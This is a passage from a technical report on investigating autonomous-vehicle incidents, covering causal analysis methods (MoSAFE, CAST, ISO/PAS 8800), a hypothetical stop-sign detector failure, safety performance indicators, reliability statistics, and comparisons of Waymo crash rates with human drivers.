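Lawyers and insurers may want to know what share of a crash each factor caused. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* concludes that there is no single easy way to determine this. When a collision required two errors, a 70/30 split has little meaning, because removing either error would have prevented the collision.

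### Working backwards with STEAM and MoSAFE

Czarnecki and Kuwajima offer a more systematic way to judge whether an error was large enough to matter. Their STEAM model describes errors as sequences over time, and their MoSAFE method uses a model of the vehicle to calculate which sequences are dangerous. Although they designed MoSAFE for use before release, an investigator can apply the same reasoning to a log:

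1. Define the hazardous behaviour precisely, including how long it has to last.
2. Take the last component before the vehicle's controls and work out which errors in its input would produce that behaviour.
3. Repeat this for the component before it, and so on back towards the sensors.
4. On reaching a neural network, whose logic nobody can inspect in this way, use tests to measure how often it produces the dangerous sequence.

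Czarnecki and Kuwajima call the complete set of dangerous inputs in the second step the "weakest precondition". When they cannot calculate it exactly, they use a larger set that certainly contains it, so some of the sequences they treat as dangerous are harmless.

In their example, a car travelling at 54 km/h brakes gently for a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead and should stop 5 metres short of it. Something then interrupts the braking, and the car starts to regain speed.

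| Total time without braking | Worst possible result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | Impact at up to 19 km/h |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | Impact at up to 28 km/h |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | Impact at up to 37 km/h |
| More than 3.57 s | Impact at up to 54 km/h |

These times assume that the interruption comes at the worst moment and that the car can then brake at 8 m/s² without delay. Several short interruptions are never worse than a single interruption of the same total length at the worst moment. In one of the paper's examples, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to the same impact speed as a single 2.39-second interruption.

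Czarnecki and Kuwajima also tested complete driving software in a detailed simulator, deleting the detector's reports of the vehicle ahead for runs of consecutive frames. Their calculation predicted that 16 missing frames would be safe. The tracker could cover nine of these because it keeps an object in memory for a short time after the detector loses it. They ran 100 simulations for each number of missing frames. No collisions occurred with 23 missing frames, but collisions occurred in 17 simulations with 24 missing frames and in all 100 with 27. The calculation was cautious because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the gap.

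For this software and scene, ten missing frames in a log would not explain a crash, so the investigator would have to look for another error. The limit of 23 frames does not apply to other speeds or vehicles, but the calculation still saves a great deal of simulation. The 500 simulations took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search without the model would probably have needed orders of magnitude more.

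Some errors that look serious are harmless. If the car in the example always brakes 14% less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because it keeps recalculating how hard to brake. An investigator who ended the search at this error would have found a real flaw that did not cause the crash.

When a component has several inputs, MoSAFE uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of errors that can lead to a failure. Hazardous braking, for example, can result from missed detections, from underestimating the car's own speed, or from both. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave out the combination when they estimate the probability of hazardous braking, because they consider both errors rare and independent in their system. An investigator should not assume independence after a crash, since a single timing fault could have disturbed both inputs.

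They also question whether engineers can always meet the ISO 21448 requirement to identify the triggering condition when the detector is learned. A detector may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of a noise pattern that nobody can describe in words. Engineers may also be unable to make an image that differs from the original only in the suspected cause. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest sorting conditions into groups, such as vehicle types and weather, and measuring the rate of dangerous error sequences in each.

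Their approach is reasonable for estimating risk but less satisfactory for planning a repair. If a detector fails ten times as often in rain, the cause might be a shortage of rainy training images or water on the lens, and more images would help only with the shortage. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing the cause can help engineers address a weakness.

### From the wrong output to its origin

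Engineers can compare incidents more easily if they use the same names for the same errors. Fu and colleagues identified 16 types of wrong output in automated driving and grouped them into four categories.

| Category | Number of types | Examples | Standard for judging the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 8 | Missed object, wrong map, wrong predicted path | What was really there or really happened |
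| Traffic rule | 2 | Misread sign, failure to give way | Traffic rules |
| Motion plan | 3 | Unsafe, indecisive or surprising plan | Human judgement |
| ODD | 3 | Wrong classification of weather, road or traffic | Actual conditions |

For each type, they also recorded the responsible part of the software, the sensors involved, and whether the error typically comes and goes or lasts for several seconds. This helps an investigator decide where to look first. For instance, a wrong map is a lasting error that better object detection would not correct.

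The categories come partly from 32 road-test videos, just over ten hours in total. The researchers compared the street in the videos with the software's display and found 71 scenes with a wrong output. In 62 of them, a collision or another hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not intervened or other people had acted differently. The figures do not show how often such errors happen, because the videos were ones that somebody had chosen to publish. The display may also have left out things the software had detected.

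Fu and colleagues classified outputs rather than causes because finding a root cause requires detailed knowledge of the hardware and software. An output classified as "missed object" could result from a dirty lens, a gap in the training data or an overloaded processor.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a causal model for this part of the search. Its public pages say the model is for understanding the sources of functional insufficiencies in an AI system, and that developers use it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. The contents list has sections on the chain of cause and effect, classes of root causes, and the classification of errors by their effect on safety.

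*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, explains that developers must look for shortcomings in their datasets, what caused them and whether they could violate a safety requirement. Developers must also be able to trace each requirement for the data to a safety requirement for the AI. An investigator can follow these links backwards, from the violated requirement to the gap in the data and the decision that left it there. But this works only if the dangerous output violated a requirement.

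### A missed stop sign that meets the requirement

Hawkins describes a system that detects road signs with a camera. Safety analysts first decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, and work out the acceptable probability of missing any single sign. They then use the car's stopping distance and the number of detections it needs to respond safely to set a requirement for individual video frames. The detector must find and correctly locate the stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is on the car's path within 80 metres.

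The following incident is hypothetical. A manufacturer tests a stop-sign detector on twenty signs, with 100 frames of each. The detector finds nineteen of the signs in all their frames and the twentieth in none. It has therefore found a sign in 1,900 of 2,000 frames, or 95%, which meets the required detection rate. The manufacturer releases the software, and a car using it drives past the twentieth sign without stopping.

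Another detector might miss five frames in every hundred at random. It also scores 95%, but the chance that it misses any given run of ten frames is about 1 in 10 trillion (0.05¹⁰). So a detector that misses one sign in twenty can have the same score as one that practically never misses a sign. The requirement would protect people only if the misses were spread across all the signs, and they usually are not, because successive frames of a sign look much alike.

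The investigation has therefore found an error in the model and an error in the requirement. If the developers only retrain the model on the missed sign, the next version could miss a different sign and still meet the requirement. A safer requirement would count signs instead of frames, for example by allowing the detector to miss at most one sign in 1,000 at the distance where the car has to start braking. To show this with 95% confidence, the developers would have to test the detector on about 3,000 different signs without a miss.

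The search then moves to the data. Hawkins's developers have about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign and require the same number for each class, or roughly 1,200 images of stop signs. They do not require a minimum number of different signs. If each sign supplied 30 images, the dataset would contain only 40 different stop signs, and even recognising all of them could not rule out a miss rate of 7%.

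The developers also set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If they split the images at random, pictures of the same sign would end up in both the training and test data, and the test would overstate the detector's performance.

The images come from Germany, although the car will drive in the United Kingdom. The developers remove signs that British roads do not have, but this does not correct for position. Signs usually stand on the right in Germany and on the left in Britain, so an investigator should check whether the detector does worse with signs on the left. The sign's condition may matter too. Hawkins's list includes signs that are unobscured, 10% obscured or 50% obscured, so if a hedge hid 70% of the missed sign, nobody had tested the detector under that condition.

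The investigator next examines the architecture. Hawkins's vehicle has several parallel channels of information, so the investigator has to find out why none of the others made up for the detector's miss. The car may also have used a map that was last updated before the council put up the sign. Hawkins mentions that a system may use the car's GPS location to estimate how likely a stop sign is, which helps to reject false detections. The same method could lead the car to reject a real sign that is missing from the map.

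If the map had included the sign, the car might have braked for it, perhaps late. An engineer who looked only at the braking might blame the planner for being slow, even though the detector had missed the sign.

The search ends with the review before release. In Hawkins's process, people outside the development team create the data for the final test. This makes it harder for developers to choose easy examples, but it does not help if the requirement is faulty. The independent testers would also pool the frames, get 95% and pass the detector. The developers' own measure combines finding and locating signs into one score, which must be at least 0.90. This score is also an average, so it can hide the same weakness.

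A reviewer could have found the flaw by asking whether a dangerous detector could meet the requirement. The same question reveals a problem in Hawkins's requirement that, where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this allows false detections in almost every frame, although Hawkins presumably means the opposite. However, the use case shows one pass through a process that Hawkins expects developers to repeat, and it explicitly allows them to go back and refine the requirements.

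### Searching beyond the vehicle with CAST

The missed sign also raises the question of why so many people accepted the 95% requirement. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a method for answering such questions, treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level, from the driver or the software up to the regulator, is responsible for keeping the level below it within safe limits, and needs accurate feedback to do so.

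MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* describes a method in which investigators start with the hazard and the physical events, then examine whoever was directly in control, and then the organisations that influenced them. At each level they record the person's or organisation's responsibilities, unsafe actions and mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances that made the decision seem reasonable.

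MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short. The pilots had not checked their compass heading against the runway, but an investigator who stopped there would have missed other factors. Construction had changed the route to the runway, and the pilots' chart did not show this. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, which left it out of the crew's flight papers. A single air traffic controller was doing two jobs because the guidance calling for two people was only verbal. The airport authority believed that following the federal guidelines was enough.

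A CAST analysis of the invented stop-sign incident might look like this:

| Who or what was in control | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Stop at stop signs | Drove on | There was no sign |
| Requirements engineers | Turn the acceptable risk into a requirement | Pooled the frames of all signs | Misses would be spread across signs |
| Test team | Look for dangerous weaknesses | Reported only the overall score | The requirement described a safe detector |
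| Release managers | Hold back unsafe software | Approved the release | A passed test meant an acceptable risk |
| Approval authority | Examine the safety argument | Accepted the score | Independent testing would reveal a weak detector |

The circumstances matter as much as the beliefs. Perhaps the test software could not group frames by sign, or the team had only a week for the review. Either problem would affect the company's other detectors too, so correcting it could prevent incidents unrelated to stop signs.

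Manufacturers may already have some of the material a CAST investigation needs. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a company that has done a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in advance, can start quickly because CAST uses the same kind of control diagram. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an STPA example in an annex.

The RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, compared CAST with other methods in 2019 by applying them to the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The NTSB had traced the causes of that crash as far as Uber's safety culture, so CAST is not the only way to trace causes to management. Evidence that CAST teaches people more than conventional methods is thin. In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, a trained hospital safety team learned more about an incident with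 CAST than with the conventional method, including why managers had made unsafe decisions. The comparison covered only one team and one incident, which did not involve cars.

The main objection to CAST is that almost every organisation has tight budgets and poor communication, so a search for organisational weaknesses will nearly always find some, whether or not they contributed to the incident. Engineers can use simulation to test whether a better detector would have prevented a crash, but investigators can't rerun a project without its deadline to test whether the deadline mattered. They can partly make up for this by comparing projects. If a deadline shortened the review for three teams and only one missed a faulty requirement, the deadline is a weaker explanation than if all three missed one. CAST also takes a lot of work, so a company with thousands of near-collisions has to reserve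 it for serious or recurring ones.

*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing accidents in systems with several autonomous agents, notes that CAST is deliberately designed to explain why and how an accident happened, not to assign blame. Courts and insurers also need to know who was responsible and to what extent. The same records can serve both purposes, though this may make people less candid.

### End-to-end models

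The first wrong output is much harder to find when one network turns camera images directly into a planned path, because the log may contain no intermediate outputs to check. A conventional system also contains networks that nobody can fully explain, but an investigator can at least tell which one went wrong.

Engineers can still experiment on the inputs. Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end network passed too close to a cyclist. Engineers can edit her out of the images and run the network again. If the plan stays the same, her presence had no effect on it. But they still don't know whether the network failed to detect her or gave her too little weight, and the edited images may themselves cause the network to make errors.

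Some end-to-end networks also produce a list of detected objects, for a display or to help with training. If the cyclist is on the list, the network had information about her, but the part that plans the path may not have used it. Engineers can get stronger evidence of whether it did by altering the internal values that seem to represent the cyclist. If the plan changes, it depended on those values, but the right values can be hard to find in a large network.

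A statistical approach requires less knowledge of the network. Engineers could insert cyclists into 1,000 recorded scenes and find that the car leaves too little room in 8% of scenes where the sun is low and 0.5% of the others. That would be a good reason not to drive when the sun is low, but the engineers still would not know whether to change the camera, the training data or the way the network learns to plan.

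An end-to-end design can avoid some errors because it does not have to reduce a complicated scene to a fixed list of objects. Being difficult to investigate therefore does not prove that it is less safe. But a manufacturer that cannot locate a weakness relies more on broad retraining, and has less reason to be confident that the retraining has removed it.

### Stopping too early

Investigations often end at the person closest to the accident. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* quotes MIT professor Nancy Leveson's observation that if a system has human operators, they are most likely to get the blame. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 American railway workers died coupling trains, and managers blamed the workers' errors. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand, and the fatality rate fell.

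Hindsight makes it easier to blame people. After a crash, an engineer's note about a missed sign looks like an obvious warning. If the team had 300 open reports that seemed equally serious at the time, an investigator will learn more by asking how the team ranked them than by asking why it ignored that one. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators to work out why people's actions made sense to them at the time, because listing what they should have done doesn't explain what they did.

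Hindsight also affects technical judgements. Someone who knows that a video contains a cyclist will see a cyclist in an ambiguous dark smudge. Investigators can reduce this bias by mixing the video with others and showing them to people who do not know which one ended in a crash.

Engineers who find a strange object in the images from an AI incident may also be tempted to add similar pictures to the training data and close the investigation. MIT OpenCourseWare compares fixing symptoms in this way to a game of "whack a mole", because the process that produced the problem goes on producing others.

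Engineers can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts failures in other recordings. If they think the detector missed the stop sign because of the hedge, they can collect recordings of 50 other signs that are mostly hidden and 50 that are in plain view. If the detector misses 15 of the hidden signs and one of the visible ones, the explanation is well supported. If it misses three hidden signs and two visible ones, the hedge probably had little to do with the failure, and they should keep looking for the cause.

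## Testing the safety argument against field data

Investigators can explain an incident without showing whether the vehicle is still acceptably safe. For example, a detector may have missed a stop sign behind a hedge, but the manufacturer may already have allowed for a few missed signs. Engineers therefore compare the incident with the safety argument, which divides the claim that the vehicle is safe enough into smaller claims and supports the smallest with evidence. This works only if someone decided in advance which observations would count against each claim.

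### Turning a claim into an indicator

UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to define safety performance indicators. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane explain that an indicator has a measured quantity, a threshold and a link to one claim in the safety argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

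A general performance statistic lacks either a threshold or a link to the safety argument. For example, Koopman and Kane note that smooth cornering matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even a perception statistic is not an indicator by itself. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough if other sensors detect nearly all of the objects it misses, but far too weak if the car relies on the camera alone.

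According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of the UL 4600 standard required manufacturers to support their perception claims with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but did not prescribe specific tests.

The following indicators, with invented thresholds, cover the three kinds of belief that an incident can contradict.

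| Subject | Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development measure | The training data include the sign designs used in the ODD | Sign designs found on the road but not in the data | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Architectural measure | The radar detects almost every obstacle that the camera misses | Share of the camera's misses that the radar also missed | 1 in 1,000 |
| Usage assumption | Drivers respond to take-over requests within ten seconds | Share of requests without a response in that time | 1 in 1,000 |

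The sign indicator can cross its threshold before any car has run a stop sign. The radar indicator needs offline re-perception or another independent source to find obstacles that both sensors missed.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading indicators, such as the number of times a fail-safe activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

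An indicator can refute a claim but cannot prove it. The radar figure, for example, may look good because nobody has examined any foggy nights. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators too. If a car crashes and no indicator lower in the argument had crossed its threshold, the manufacturer needs better indicators. In the invented stop-sign incident in section 7, the detector met its 95% requirement and the car still drove past the sign.

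They also raise objections to their own scheme. A safety argument for an automated car has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and engineers may not finish analysing a warning before someone gets hurt.

### When one event is enough

Some claims rule out an event completely. If a manufacturer claims that its traffic-jam system cannot switch on above 60 km/h, one confirmed activation at 80 km/h refutes the claim, however far the fleet has driven without one. Engineers have to check that the speed reading was correct, but they don't need a statistical test to reject the claim.

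Absolute claims suit simple rules that engineers can verify in the code, but not learned perception. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of requiring a system to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre, which no current perception system can do every time. A manufacturer that claimed its system always met this requirement would soon see the claim refuted and would learn little from the refutation.

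Claims about perception usually allow a certain rate of errors. Koopman and Kane describe a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may fall within this budget, so engineers have to consider how far the whole fleet has driven. At the claimed rate, a fleet has a 55% chance of at least one incident in 80 million kilometres. The chance in 2 million kilometres is only 2%, so an incident that early is a good reason to doubt the claim.

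*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) makes a similar point about the fatal Uber crash of 2018, which happened well before anyone would have expected based on human fatality rates.

### Four events where the claim allows one

A manufacturer might claim that its cars brake hard for no reason at most once per 100,000 kilometres on average. Suppose engineers confirm four such events in the first 100,000 kilometres after release. Four events could still occur by chance if the claim were true, so the engineers need to work out how likely that is.

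The Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* events when the expected number is *μ*:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With one event expected, the probabilities are:

| Events in 100,000 km | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% |

If the true rate were one event per 100,000 kilometres, four or more events would occur only about 1.9% of the time, so the result is strong evidence against the claim. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how credible it was beforehand, so it is not simply 1.9%. Four events are too few to show how bad the problem is, because the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.1 to 10.2.

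The calculation is valid only if the engineers chose the distance before they saw the events. A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres covers 100 stretches of 100,000 kilometres, and about two of these would contain four or more events even if the claimed rate were correct. Checking many indicators creates the same problem. With 50 independent indicators like this one, all exactly at their claimed rates, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%.

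An alarm set at four events can also miss a real problem. If the true rate were three per 100,000 kilometres, three times the claimed rate, the alarm would go off only 35% of the time. If engineers instead counted over 500,000 kilometres and set the alarm at eleven events, the chance of a false alarm would be 1.4%, and they would detect a tripled rate 88% of the time. But they would have to wait five times as long, and at the tripled rate about fifteen events would happen in the meantime. For dangerous events, an earlier alarm may be better even if it is sometimes wrong.

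The Poisson distribution assumes that the rate is constant and that one event does not make another more likely. Both assumptions fail if all four cars braked for the same misleading shadow under the same bridge on one afternoon. If events always came in groups of four, an average of one event per 100,000 kilometres would mean one group per 400,000 kilometres. The chance of seeing at least one group in 100,000 kilometres would be 22%, so four events would be weak evidence against the claimed average.

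*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) represents the clustering of failures with two unknown probabilities: the chance that any run of the software fails, and the chance that a run fails if the previous run failed. If the two are equal, failures are independent. If the second is 75%, failures come in unbroken series of four on average.

Clustering weakens the evidence about the average rate, but the bridge still exposes a specific weakness that the manufacturer can fix. Clusters can also be dangerous in themselves. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update or a large power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once, which would invalidate forecasts that assume independent failures.

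### What a record without failures shows

If the true rate of an event is *r* per kilometre, the chance of driving *D* kilometres without one is e^(−rD). That chance falls to 5% when *rD* is about 3. After *D* kilometres without an event, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*D*, a result known as the rule of three.

To support a claim of at most one event per 100,000 kilometres, the fleet has to drive 300,000 kilometres without one. A clean record over 100,000 kilometres shows only that the rate is probably below three per 100,000 kilometres. If the events came in groups of four, the fleet would need 1.2 million kilometres.

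Koopman and Widen put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles of driving. An automated fleet would have to drive 222 million miles (357 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. The company would probably update the software many times over that distance, so much of the record would come from old versions.

The rule of three also leaves out everything the engineers knew before the cars started driving. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the driving record. However, engineers can rarely justify a probability for every possible rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to automated vehicles, which requires engineers to state only a few beliefs. The method then uses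 the prior that gives the least favourable result among those consistent with these beliefs.

In a simple case, engineers claim that the rate is at most *p*. Before release, they have a confidence of *θ* that they met a stricter target, *ε*. The least favourable possibility is that the true rate is either exactly *ε* or just above *p*. After *D* kilometres without an event, their confidence in the claim should be at least

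θe^(−εD) / (θe^(−εD) + (1 − θ)e^(−pD))

Suppose the claim is one event per 100,000 kilometres and the target is one per million. If the engineers were 90% confident beforehand of meeting the target, driving 100,000 kilometres without an event raises their confidence in the claim to 96%. If they were only 50% confident of meeting the target, their confidence in the claim rises to 71%. The reasoning behind the rule of three, which uses no prior belief, gives 63% confidence for the same distance.

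The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, and if the engineer's prior is overconfident, the result will be too. A prior belief of 90% needs its own evidence, such as the record of earlier products from the same development process.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews extensions of the method. In "confidence bootstrapping", a company starts with a limited deployment and expands it as safe driving accumulates, which limits the harm if its initial confidence was wrong. Other researchers use the driving record from before a software change to support claims about the new version, assuming, for example, that the change was an improvement. The paper also cites work on cases where the necessary amount of driving is still infeasible.

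### Estimating risk from the parts

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assessed the Personal Pilot system discussed in section 4. Its main contribution is a way to reduce the amount of driving by testing components separately and calculating the risk of the whole system. The paper illustrates the method with simplified numbers.

In one example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect her. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. The framework estimates the probability of a miss as

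(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

so even the sensor with no misses has an estimated probability of 1 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete car, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as many encounters.

This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. The framework supports that assumption by using different types of sensor and training them on separate data, and it models shared causes of failure that engineers have identified. But if spray from lorries blinded two sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Field data can reveal the problem if engineers count the cases that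 more than one sensor misses, as the radar indicator above does.

The framework also divides the risk of injury in a sudden hazard into four factors:

injuries per hour = λ × p_b × p_c × p_i

Here *λ* is how often the scenario occurs per hour, *p_b* the chance that the car responds dangerously, *p_c* the chance that this leads to a collision and *p_i* the chance that the collision injures someone. In the paper's example, another vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. In simulation, the rate of severe or fatal injuries in this scenario was about 1.1 per million hours, roughly seven times the rate for human drivers in all scenarios combined. The engineers traced most of the risk to the car's speed and limited how much faster it could drive than traffic in the next lane.

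Each factor can have its own indicator after release. If fleet data showed that vehicles block the lane every 25 hours instead of every 50, the estimated risk would double even though the software had not changed. An investigator who looked only for software errors would miss this increase.

BMW's framework describes a round-the-clock team that analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet and can shut the system down on a stretch of road where incidents cluster. It states that the system is performing within expectations but gives no field data to support this, so outsiders cannot compare predicted risk with observed risk.

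### How Waymo's crash rates compare with those of humans

The framework's goal is a "positive risk balance", which means that the average risk is lower with the system switched on than with a human driving. Most of the public evidence on whether automated cars achieve this comes from Waymo's driverless taxis.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* by Kusano and colleagues (2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million kilometres) through January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than the human benchmarks for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%).

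Waymo supplied the mileage, and its cars were not yet driving on motorways without a human driver. The human benchmark is also uncertain because people do not report every crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, cite an estimate that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and explain that Kusano and colleagues added estimated unreported crashes to the human total. This uncertainty matters less when the difference between the crash rates is large. If a correction of that size were entirely wrong, a reduction of 96% would become 94%.

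Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check in a study, not yet peer-reviewed, that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in July 2026. They read the reports that companies sent to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco.

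The table shows selected results. The expected numbers follow from the human rates in the study.

| Crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Vehicle behind hit the Waymo car | 13 | 22 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
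| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | Not calculated |

The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance, but the data provide almost no evidence about deaths. At the human rate, there would be about a 33% chance of no fatal crash over this distance. The three crashes with cyclists are compatible with a risk well below that of human drivers, or with a risk more than three times as high as theirs.

Waymo cars were hit from behind by another vehicle in 20% of their crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers, even though this happened to Waymo cars 40% less often per mile. Waymo's rates for other types of crash were even further below those of human drivers, so this type made up a larger share of its total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it can cover companies that do not publish their mileage but cannot show whether any type has become more frequent.

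Deciding which crashes to count required judgement because the companies' reports were often vague or redacted. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. That is a real benefit, but it means that comparing injury crashes makes the cars' driving look better than it is.

Koopman and Widen also suggest that a new car's equipment may account for its good record, an effect they call a "risk subsidy". Automatic emergency braking could make a car safer than the average older car even if its automated driving made it more dangerous. They cite an analysis in which, after adjustment, early users of an automation feature crashed 11% more often with it switched on.

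*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance data over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance. The similar figures suggest that equipment does not explain Waymo's results.

Newer figures from Waymo include 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. If these are right, they largely settle the question about cyclists left open by the 64 crashes.

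### Why a low average may not be enough

Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not make a deployment "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

Koopman and Widen object mainly to how the remaining harm is distributed. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept this if the company could fix the fault at a reasonable cost. Forty years of good driving does not excuse a human driver in court for running a red light, and Koopman and Widen want automated vehicles held to the same standard.

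In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design problem linked to a pattern of incidents, and has not historically weighed the vehicle's overall record against it. Tesla, for example, had to recall software that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 9 km/h. Waymo's repeated failures to stop for school buses are a similar pattern, even though its overall crash rate is low.

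Koopman and Widen also object to shifting risk onto particular people. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Their evidence that robotaxis have shifted risk in practice is weaker. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the small and disadvantaged Tenderloin district. But the district also has unusually many emergency calls, so it would have more such incidents even if robotaxis behaved the same everywhere. The reports show that robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, but not that they made the district's residents less safe overall.

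Those who judge automated vehicles by their average safety reply that delaying deployment leads to avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen cite Kalra and Groves (2017), who popularised the argument for deploying them once they are 10% safer than human drivers. A good average is a reason not to withdraw a fleet, but it does not justify leaving a defect alone. On Teoh and colleagues' figures, replacing 10 million miles of Waymo's driving with average human driving would add about 28 crashes. If a defect caused one crash in that distance, withdrawing the whole fleet would do far more harm than good, assuming the crashes were equally severe. But if the defect occurred only on streets that made up 1% of the distance, avoiding those streets would add about 0.3 crashes and prevent one.

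The two sides also disagree about which crashes to count. BMW's framework excludes crashes that another road user caused and the automated car could not have prevented. Koopman and Widen want companies' cars to beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes combined. If only at-fault crashes counted, rear-end crashes that follow false braking could be left out. Counting all crashes seems the better starting point, because a company that decides which crashes its cars could have prevented is judging its own performance.

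Koopman (2024) proposes defining acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint in the safety argument. A manufacturer could then claim separately that its average crash rate is below that of human drivers, that cyclists face no higher risk than before, and that its cars stop for school buses. Each claim would have its own indicator, and success on one could not make up for failure on another.

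Evidence accumulates much more slowly for a small group of road users than for the average. At the human drivers' crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, a fleet would have one crash with a cyclist about every 20 million miles. Even without any such crashes, it would need about 60 million miles to show that its rate was lower. Until a company has that much data, it has to rely on leading indicators, such as how often its cars detect cyclists late or pass them too closely.

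## Changing the measures and checking that the change worked

Once investigators have explained an incident and found that it contradicts the safety argument, the manufacturer has to decide what to change. Retraining the AI is one option, but often not the quickest or best. The manufacturer then has to show that the change removed the weakness without creating another.

### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response | Main drawback |
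|---|---|---|
| The system fails in conditions that the car can recognise | Restrict the ODD | People lose part of the service, and the car may misjudge the conditions |
| One component's errors reach the brakes or steering unchecked | Add or retune an architectural measure, such as a monitor | False alarms, or a shared weakness that defeats both the component and its backup |
| The requirement or the data left something out | Correct them and retrain | Retraining can cause new errors |
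| Drivers misunderstand the system | Change the displays, alerts or controls | Drivers may ignore the change or switch it off |
| Several reviews missed similar weaknesses | Change the development process | It takes months, and the benefit is hard to measure |

A response that does not match the finding wastes time. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software because, on higher-speed roads, its robotaxis could slow down without stopping after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software had already detected the water, so it needed a different rule for how to respond, and training it on more pictures of floods would probably not have helped.

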